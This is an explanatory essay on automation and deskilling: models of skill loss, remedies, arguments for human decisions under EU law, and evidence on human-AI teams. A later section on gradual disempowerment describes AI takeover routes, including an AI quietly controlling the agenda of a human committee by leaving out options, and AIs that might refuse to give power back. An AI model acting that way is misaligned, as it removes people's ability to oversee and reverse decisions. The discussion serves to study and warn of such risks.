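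In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over if the controls fail. Her five-step argument starts from the leftover problem.

1. The operator keeps the leftover tasks, including taking over in an emergency.
2. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.
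3. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator moves the process smoothly to a new level in a few actions. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction.
4. Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
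5. Watching the controls doesn't keep anyone in practice. Attention to a quiet display lapses after about half an hour, and operators who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation therefore removes the practice that operators need for the work it leaves them. More reliable controls give operators less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the operators of 1983 had once run their plants by hand and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have learned those skills.

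Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The argument also applies to offices, with one difference. Plant operators also had to know what the process was doing at that moment, and some came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A claims handler doesn't need this because the file can wait, but a handler who no longer reads policies still has the problem in the fourth step.

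Bainbridge gave no figures for how fast skill fades or how much output is worth giving up to preserve it. Several recent models try to provide them.

### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a decision-maker who chooses u, the share of the work to hand to AI. The worker's skill, S, is also what they would produce without AI. Output is

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

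The first part is the worker's own output on the share of work they keep. In the second, a is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, b is how much its value depends on the user's skill, and c accounts for the smaller gain from each further piece of work, since people hand over the easiest work first. Over time, skill moves towards (1 − u) times the worker's ceiling, so someone who hands over half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill. Caosun and Aral mostly assume a learning rate of 0.3 a year, at which a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years.

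Suppose that a = 0.6, b = 0.8, c = 0.5 and the ceiling is 1. The worker starts at the ceiling, so output without AI is 1. A manager who looks only at today's output will hand over 0.6 − 0.2S of the work, which is 40% at the start. As the worker's skill S falls, the AI looks better by comparison and the manager hands over a larger share.

| Time since adoption | Share handed to AI | Skill | Output |
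|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 42% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 3 years | 45% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 5 years | 47% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 10 years | 49% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Long run | 50% | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Output falls below its old level within ten months. The manager may never notice why, because on every date in the table the worker does better with AI than without it. The AI adds 0.08 to what the worker can do alone at the start and 0.125 in the long run, so its measured benefit grows while output falls. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, warns of this measurement trap, in which a system seems to improve because the benchmark is getting worse faster than the system is.

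A far-sighted manager also counts the output that lost skill would have produced in later years. Handing over the first slice of work gains a + b − 1 = 0.4 per unit today but loses 0.3/(d + 0.3) per unit in discounted future output, where d is the annual discount rate. If d is 10%, the loss is 0.75, so the manager hands over nothing and output stays at 1. Discounted at that rate, the stream of output is worth 10, compared with about 7.6 under the short-sighted manager. A manager gains from handing over work only if they discount at more than 45% a year, equivalent to a horizon of a little over two years. A manager with a one-year horizon ends up handing over about 22%, and output settles at 0.85.

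If the AI is more useful than in this example, even a patient decision-maker can accept a permanent loss later because the early gains outweigh it. In one of Caosun and Aral's own examples, a worker planning a ten-year career hands over 14% of the work and keeps 86% of their skill, and long-run output ends up about 1% lower than without AI. A manager who expects to stay three years hands over 26%, which leaves the worker with 75% of their skill and long-run output about 6% lower than without AI.

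Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which AI leaves the worker worse off over a whole career than if it had never arrived. Workers who decide for themselves how much to use AI can't fall into the trap, because they could always choose not to use it. The trap occurs only when someone else decides, and that person either has a much shorter time horizon than the worker or ignores what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere, such as in finding another job. Warning managers about skill loss therefore won't remove the trap, since in the model they already know about it.

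The model assumes that using AI always displaces practice and never teaches anything. It also holds a and b fixed, although AI keeps improving. Its most useful result is probably that output figures can't show whether a firm is in trouble, and that result doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### What a fallback worker is worth

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an AI that sometimes breaks down, leaving the worker to do the task alone. The AI in the augmentation trap never does. The firm employs workers who are worse than the AI and decides how much to involve them. Involving them lowers output now, so a firm whose workers can't leave does it only to make them better at the task for when the AI fails.

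Singh and colleagues separate an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Suppose more involvement would raise a claims handler's unaided score from 70 correct decisions in 100 to 80, and the software is unavailable for 10% of claims. The improvement matters only for that 10%, so the insurer gains one correct decision per 100 claims. That gain halves if the software fails half as often, but it stays the same if the software becomes more accurate when it works, because the handler isn't deciding those claims.

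Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because in this model workers learn partly from the AI's failures. At the learning and forgetting rates Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations, a worker needs an involvement level of 57% to hold their skill steady when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony, because as the AI becomes more reliable, keeping a worker skilled enough to take over is worth less to the firm and requires more involvement.

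When workers can't change employers, the firm involves its least skilled workers the most. They are furthest below the AI and learn the most from each hour. An extra point of skill also raises their wages less than it would a more skilled worker's. The firm stops once they are good enough to serve as a fallback.

This can reverse when workers can move freely between employers. If two firms have to pay the same wage for the same skill, as salary bands often require, they can't outbid each other, so they compete on how much a job teaches. Learning matters most to workers close to the AI's level, because additional skill raises their future pay the most. Involving them also reduces output the least, because their work is nearly as good as the AI's. The firms may then shift their investment from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those below the AI.

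The AI's capability now matters too, because workers can learn more from a better AI, which makes the job more attractive. Greater reliability can lead firms to involve workers either more or less. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, firms involve workers most when the AI fails about half the time. If workers care little about what a job teaches, their freedom to change jobs only reduces firms' investment in training, because a trained worker may take the skill elsewhere.

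These results are theoretical, and the reversal holds only under certain conditions on wages and skill. If it also holds outside the model, beginners would get the least practice in an open labour market. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed. Claims software gives no sign when it misreads a clause, so an insurer needs people skilled enough to notice the error as well as do the work.

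### Losses that depend on the start, and losses that last

In most of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker's long-run skill doesn't depend on where they start, and lost skill comes back at the same rate however far it has fallen. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) lets reliance change with experience, so that people delegate more when the AI does better than they do alone and less when it does worse. Someone who delegates loses skill, which makes the AI look even better by comparison, so people end up either delegating nothing and having full skill or delegating everything and having none.

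The tipping point between the two depends on a person's starting skill and how much they already delegate. At Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, the AI has a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equally skilled person eventually reaches full skill if they delegate 30% of the work, but loses all skill if they delegate 40%. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the tipping point for that person falls to 11% or lower. Beginners reach the tipping point at lower levels of delegation than experienced people, so early practice matters most for them.

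Caosun and Aral find a similar split when AI adds much more for weak workers than for strong ones. In their example, workers whose skill starts below about 1.67 out of 5 lose all of it, and those who start above that level reach 5. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) also find that skills polarise, in a model where people choose how much effort to make.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and treat the loss as almost permanent. In their model, learning requires existing skill, so someone who has lost nearly all of it relearns very slowly even after the AI is gone. Recovery takes 78 time units if almost no capacity to relearn remains and 28 if a quarter of it does. They conclude that a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. This is hard to believe for individuals, since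 people learn trades from nothing every year, but it is more plausible for an institution that has also lost its teachers, manuals and apprenticeships.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold or the irreversibility. The choice of model still matters to a manager, because a firm can wait for signs of trouble and then retrain people only if lost skill comes back steadily. If recovery depends on the starting level of skill, or hardly happens, the firm has to act while people are still good at the work and there is little sign of a problem.

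### Ways to keep people in practice

**Regular work without AI.** Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Where operators can't practise on the real process, she recommended simulators. These can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. In simulations by Park and colleagues with a very capable AI, working without it one day in five raised long-run skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, still well short of the 0.5 they treat as resilient. Reaching 0.5 took two days in five.

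In the worked example of the augmentation trap, limiting AI to 20% of the work leaves long-run output at about 0.87 instead of 0.625, but output on the first day rises to 1.06 instead of 1.08.

One approach to keeping people practised is to have them form their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Caosun and Aral suggest that junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they read the AI's version. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) also focuses on the early stage of a task, when someone sets goals and breaks down the work. It cites studies in which programmers and students who delegated everything to AI lost understanding, while some other ways of using AI preserved it.

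The random sample of claims that an insurer sends to both a handler and the software, to keep its error figures current, could also serve as this kind of practice. The insurer would give up the time that the software would have saved on those claims.

Caosun and Aral expect such designs to make the AI's value depend more on the user's skill, raising b and lowering a. If a falls to 0.4 and b rises to 1 in the worked example, a short-sighted manager still starts by handing over 40% of the work, with output at 1.08, but output settles at 0.68 instead of 0.625. The 20% limit raises long-run output by far more. A redesign that raised b without lowering a could make things worse, because the short-sighted manager would respond by handing over more work.

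**Giving juniors the work they learn from.** Junior employees used to learn on routine work, which is now the easiest to automate. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) adds junior and senior staff to the April 2026 version of the augmentation trap, which Caosun and Aral have since revised. In the extended model, juniors become seniors only by practising on tasks that the AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these every year. The firm therefore has to deliberately give some of them to juniors and make the juniors answerable for the results.

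In Catrinescu's main scenario, the firm runs short of senior staff in 2032. It loses 1.5% of its output by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The dates are rough because they depend on how fast AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge, which nobody has measured.

A firm can assign such work with a simple rule. Heydari simulated a process with several specialised stages and too few people to review them all. Reviewing built skill, so the best assignment depended on what people had already learned. Assigning reviews on that basis beat any schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the gain.

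Any of these remedies can become an empty routine, and practice that follows a script may teach little beyond the script. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that few of the usual solutions would work without the variability in what people do.

These remedies also reduce output today, so a manager judged on this quarter's results is likely to drop them. Caosun and Aral propose testing staff periodically without AI and tying part of a manager's pay to how their staff's skills develop over several years. This is probably the most important remedy, because it gives the manager a reason to use the others.

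### Which skills to let go

People have always lost skills to tools, usually without regret, though Plato objected that writing would weaken memory. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They leave open whether generative AI will have the same effect. One reason for doubt is that a student with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can make that decision too.

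People can also use the time a machine frees to learn something else, which Caosun and Aral say their model leaves out. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When people put all the time saved on one skill into the other, their overall ability rose modestly, but only while the AI was weak at the second skill. That weakens the case for simply moving people to the next task up.

The case for letting a skill go is strongest when a machine does the work better than a person at their peak. In the worked example this happens once a exceeds 1.5, because the AI alone then produces more than 1. Caosun and Aral give data entry and standard letters as examples. Having people practise such work reduces output every day to maintain a fallback that the firm may never need.

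Before deciding whether to keep a skill, a firm should ask whether a person could help at all. Bainbridge noted that a plant that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If no such response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Practice is useful in the remaining cases, where shutting down is difficult or expensive and a person has time to respond.

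For those cases, the choice depends on how long it takes to relearn the skill, how likely the machine is to fail, and how much harm follows if nobody can step in. A skill is worth keeping if

chance of failure in a year × weeks with nobody able to do the work × harm per week > yearly cost of practice

The gap lasts until the machine is working again or people have relearned the job, whichever comes first. In the earlier example, sending handlers 20 ordinary claims a week cost the insurer $1,300 a week, or $67,600 a year. Suppose the software has a one-in-ten chance each year of failing for eight weeks, and handlers who are out of practice would need six weeks to recover. If each of those six weeks costs the insurer $50,000, the expected loss is $30,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the practice. At $150,000 a week the expected loss is $90,000 a year, so the practice is worth paying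 for.

Another supplier's software could also be the fallback. If it could take over within a week, the expected loss would fall to $15,000 even at the higher figure. But this works only if that software doesn't fail on the same claims as the first system.

| Skill | Time to relearn | Chance of needing it | Harm if nobody can step in | Plausible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a computer system | Days | Moderate | Late payments | Let it go |
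| Reading a policy against a loss | Months | Low for ordinary claims, higher for unusual ones | Wrongful refusals | Keep some of the staff in practice |
| Maintaining old COBOL systems | Months or more, with few teachers | Low until a crisis | Unemployed people without benefits | Keep a reserve of programmers |
| Landing an airliner by hand | Months | Low | Deaths | Keep every pilot in practice |

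The chance of failure is the hardest of these to estimate, since a machine can be wrong for months before anyone notices. The time to relearn can also change without the firm doing anything. For example, an insurer that plans to hire experienced handlers in an emergency depends on other insurers having kept theirs in practice.

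## Keep people in charge of what matters to them

An insurer might keep its claims handlers in practice in case its software fails. Supporters of the sixth view think people should keep some work even if the software never fails. They give four reasons, which are easy to confuse: the work may be good for the person who does it, the person it affects may be entitled to a human decision, someone has to be accountable for the result, and a society that hands enough decisions to machines may be unable to take them back.

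All four are easy to accept when people do the work better than machines, so a case where they do it worse is more useful. Suppose 1,000 people a week apply to a public office for disability benefit, and 600 of them are entitled to it. Officers get 20% of claims wrong and a machine gets 10% wrong, and these rates are the same for entitled and unentitled applicants. If officers decided every claim, they would wrongly refuse 120 people a week and wrongly pay 80, while the machine would wrongly refuse 60 and wrongly pay 40.

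### The good of doing the work

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that people may lose moral skills as machines take over the situations in which people practise those skills. Vallor argued that good character depends on moral skills, that people acquire them through practice, and that machines reduce this practice. The examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. Vallor thought technology could also strengthen moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way.

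The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, puts this premise strongly, treating moral judgment as a skill that develops only through experience. It proposes testing the argument with philosophical analysis and psychology experiments rather than waiting for a long-term study, because the technology is so new and powerful. A benefits officer practises moral judgment when she decides whether depression excuses a missed deadline. She also practises it at home and with colleagues, so losing this part of her job would probably weaken her judgment of applicants more than her character as a whole.

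Danaher and Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that a person achieves something only if the result owes enough to their own effort and skill. An officer who untangles a contradictory medical history and gets someone the right payment has achieved something. If she approves the same payment on a machine's advice, the applicant is just as well off, but the achievement is hardly hers. In a year-long study by Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, some cancer specialists worried about becoming "bystanders in their own practice".

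Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak version of this argument, that automation removes some chances for achievement, from a strong version, that it removes more than it creates. Examples like the officer's support only the weak version, since she might achieve more by using the freed time to help applicants find work.

Even the strong version of the argument would not settle the benefits case. Keeping the decisions with officers for the officers' sake means wrongly refusing 60 more people a week, who gain nothing from the officers' fulfilment. The argument works better where the employer bears the loss, or where the difference in quality is too small to hurt anyone.

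Keeping work with people because it is good for them can also be paternalistic. An officer may find the work miserable and want the machine to take it. If her manager refuses because the work is good for her, he overrides her judgment about her own life. Vallor's argument partly meets this objection, because the people who depend on an officer's moral judgment also have an interest in it. The argument from achievement does not, and it can justify at most giving workers a say.

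### What workers want to keep

The best evidence on what workers would choose comes from Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 computer-based tasks. Workers rated only tasks they were familiar with, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether automation might cost them their job. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how well AI could do each task.

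Workers scored each task from 1 to 5 for how much they wanted AI to do it completely. The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed, though the relationship was modest. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they would accept help with administration but not with creating things.

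Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which measures how much human involvement a task needs. It starts from the person's part in the task, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes what the computer does. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | The person's part | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the AI does the task alone | Registering an application |
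| H2 | A little input at a few points | Checking income records, with an officer settling odd mismatches |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone | Assessing medical evidence |
| H4 | Input without which the AI can't finish | Drafting a support plan from what the applicant told the officer |
| H5 | Continuous involvement | Interviewing a distressed applicant |

Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of the tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose H3 most often, and only editors mostly chose H5. The experts rated 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

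The survey asked how much collaboration a task would *need* to be done effectively, so these results reflect what workers believe AI can do as well as how much control they want. Among the 28% of workers who expressed a negative view, lack of trust in AI was the most common concern, ahead of fear for their jobs. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore close as workers see better systems. The experts' ratings are uncertain too, since they agreed with one another only moderately, and AI has improved a great deal since early 2025.

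The mismatch between what workers want automated and where companies build AI is clearer. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address, and 41.0% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not much want to automate. The start-ups were spread fairly evenly over wanted and unwanted tasks, which suggests that developers pay little attention to workers' wishes. It is hard for an employer to decide what to do with tasks that AI does well but workers want to keep, which Shao and colleagues call the automation "red light" zone.

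The sample came from online work platforms and LinkedIn, and the survey excluded physical work, so it provides little evidence about carers. It also covered only the people who do the work, and an applicant for benefits may want something quite different from the officer handling the claim.

### A claim to a human decision

The second argument is on the applicant's behalf. It assumes that being judged is a relationship between people, in which the applicant can explain herself to someone who understands what a refusal would mean and could make an exception. It also assumes that a machine can't take part in that relationship, even if it reaches the right answer, and that the applicant's interest in being judged by a person justifies some loss of accuracy.

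European Union law gives people a limited version of this claim. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or on consent, such as an insurer whose software refuses claims, must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

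If a right applies only to "solely" automated decisions, an organization could avoid it by having a person sign off without really reviewing the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, a firm could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026.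 Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It imposes duties on companies that supply or use high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule on human oversight, a supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

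- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments may waive this for policing and border control.

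Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July postponed it. According to the Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as benefits software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Even then, the article will not guarantee an applicant a human decision, because an office can comply by having staff who monitor the system and can overrule it.

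In a 2020 article, "A Right to a Human Decision", the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected a general right to have a person decide. People, like models, judge individuals by the groups they belong to, and their reasoning can be just as hard to inspect. Huq thought people have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that is accurate and respects fairness, privacy and due process. In the benefits case, a right to have an officer decide would raise an entitled applicant's chance of a wrongful refusal from 10% to 20%.

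A right to appeal to a person costs much less. Suppose half of the people the machine refuses appeal, wrongly refused people are no more likely to appeal than others, and an officer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. The machine refuses 420 people, 60 of them wrongly, so officers hear 210 appeals, 30 of them from people who are entitled. The officers correct 24 of the wrongful refusals but also wrongly pay 36 people the machine had correctly refused.

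| Arrangement | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Machine decides | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Machine decides, officers hear appeals | 36 | 76 | 112 |

Appeals make the office slightly less accurate, but they reduce the number of disabled people wrongly refused money. Leaving aside the cost of the officers' time, appeals are worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment, which most people would probably accept. They work better if people who know they are entitled appeal more often, and worse if officers tend to agree with the machine.

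Letting applicants choose an officer from the start would be harder to defend. An entitled applicant who prefers a person bears the extra risk herself, but an applicant who isn't entitled would have a 20% chance of being wrongly paid by an officer and only a 10% chance with the machine. The choice would therefore attract weak claims at the public's expense.

### Someone to answer for the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the third argument in 2004. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns behaves in ways that neither its makers nor its users can fully predict. When such a machine does harm, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Danaher and Nyholm describe achievement gaps as its mirror image, since nobody may deserve the credit for a good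 result.

The law can close part of the gap without requiring anyone to make predictions. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes and manufacturers pay for defective products, often when they are not at fault themselves. Utah took a similar approach when it barred Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for its prescribing AI. But compensation does not provide an applicant with someone who can explain why the office refused her, or who has reason to feel bad about it.

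In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping machines under meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

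Neither condition requires a person to make each decision. Benefits software fails the tracking condition if it refuses people because of their postcode, even if an officer signs every letter. The office fails the tracing condition if the supplier's engineers don't know benefits law and the officials don't know how the software works. The office could meet both conditions with software that decides alone if the software weighs the reasons the law recognises and a named director understands the software and answers for its decisions. The director would have to learn the system again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

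Organisations often take the simpler route of requiring a person to approve what the machine does. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, reviewed 41 such policies in a 2022 article, "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also do harm. They make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial software, because a person seems to be watching, and they shift the blame for mistakes from the agency and supplier to the person who was supposed to catch them.

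The benefits office could easily fall into this. If it keeps one officer to approve all 420 refusals in a 40-hour week, she has under six minutes for each, against perhaps half an hour to decide a claim properly. She will approve nearly all of them, and her name will be on the 60 that are wrong. Article 14 gives her little protection, because knowing that she tends to trust the machine too much won't give her more time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance.

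Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency. It would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before going ahead. The benefits office could test its oversight by planting wrong refusals among the real cases, as Bara suggests for staged handovers. If the officer finds few of them, the office should stop presenting her signature as a safeguard and have her work on appeals instead.

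### Control that people hold together

The other three arguments apply to one decision at a time, so a society could satisfy all three even if people no longer decided anything important. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits Kulveit and colleagues (2025) with the term "gradual disempowerment", which they contrasted with a sudden loss of control to AI.

They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need them. States need taxpayers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence even if no machine turns against them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losses in others. Kulveit and colleagues thought the result could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

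The benefits office has a small version of the same problem. If a minister orders an unlawful cut, human officers can refuse, complain to a court or talk to a newspaper, whereas software can apply the cut overnight. The protection officers provide is a by-product of employing them, so comparisons of error rates don't measure it.

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make such losses measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who is in them.

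Suppose a committee of five sets the rules for disability benefit by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human majorities | Mixed majorities | All-AI majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

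When one of a group's five members is an AI, people hold 80% of the seats, but only four of the ten possible three-member majorities are all human. When two are AIs, the three people must all agree to decide anything without an AI's vote. The share of seats people hold therefore understates how quickly they lose the power to decide by themselves.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. The second route is disenfranchisement, in which organisations remove people from decisions, for example by replacing the committee with one official who follows the software's advice. The third, agenda control, is the hardest to notice. An AI that drafts the options for an all-human committee has no vote, and the committee still has ten all-human majorities, but its members can choose only from the options they are shown. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this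 "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options the AI left out.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That definition also fits a human dictatorship, so it is useful as a warning about AI only if one also checks who is in the coalition. Boudreaux argues that people might not be able to leave such a state once AIs were in control, because the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

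One objection is that a group that freely delegates a decision is exercising control. Parliaments hand interest rates to central banks and drug approval to specialist agencies, and few people call this disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* questions the assumption, shared by the gradual accounts, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People might notice the trend and change course. Both objections depend on people being able to take the decision back. A parliament can reclaim control of interest rates because it can change the law and find economists to do the work.

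This makes Moon and Boudreaux's advice on reversibility the most practical part of their report. They recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means maintaining the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how a new AI model would affect human decision-making. An ordinary office could already record the warning signs Boudreaux suggests, such as how often staff overrule the machine, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the machine handles.

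The benefits office can calculate how hard it would be to go back to deciding claims by hand. At half an hour a claim, deciding 1,000 claims a week takes 500 hours, or about 13 full-time officers. The 210 appeals take 105 hours, so fewer than three officers stay in practice. If a court ordered the office to stop using the software, even three officers could decide fewer than a quarter of the claims, and the queue would grow by nearly 800 people a week. A government that wants to be able to stop using the software has to pay for more officers than appeals require, or arrange in advance to borrow them from offices that still decide claims by hand.

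## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

Employers who keep a person working alongside a machine usually expect synergy, meaning better results than either would produce alone. If the machine is better at the task and the person adds nothing, quality doesn't justify keeping the person. Anyone who still wants a person there has to justify it on grounds of skill, accountability or control, and accept any loss of accuracy.

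### What the experiments show on average

The largest collection of evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Some experiments measured accuracy and others speed or creative quality, so the researchers converted all the results to one scale, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If people working alone average 70 on a test with a typical spread of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 75.

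People with AI beat people alone by g = 0.53, which means the typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI by itself. In those, which supplied 171 results, the person and AI together scored on average 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone, or 3.5 points on the invented test, so using only the better one would on average have given a better result.

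The loss against the better of the two is less certain than the gain over people alone. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though it stayed clearly different from zero. The comparison itself may also exaggerate the loss. Its benchmark is whichever of the two scored higher, and the higher score is more likely to include some good luck, so the benchmark is probably a little too high when the person and the AI are closely matched. The gain over people alone may be overstated too, because smaller experiments reported bigger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished.

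Results also varied widely across experiments, and chance explains only about 6% of that variation, so an insurer can't use the average to predict what will happen with its own claims. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably tested models well behind those of late 2026. It also doesn't estimate how working with AI affects learning or skill over the long run, so it isn't evidence for or against the view that people should stay in practice.

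AI agents did nearly all of the analysis, including searching 15,495 records, choosing the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company rechecked a further 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. These checks are fairly reassuring about the numbers, but the samples were too small to show how many eligible studies the agents missed.

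The pattern is older than generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, used conventional methods to collect 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with earlier kinds of AI. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the machine. The newer collection has almost no studies in common with this one. Its loss looks larger, but the margins of error overlap, so there is no good evidence that combinations are getting worse.

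### When the person is the better one

The 2024 analysis also found that when people working alone outperformed the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Both outcomes occurred in one of the experiments, on different tasks with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

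| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

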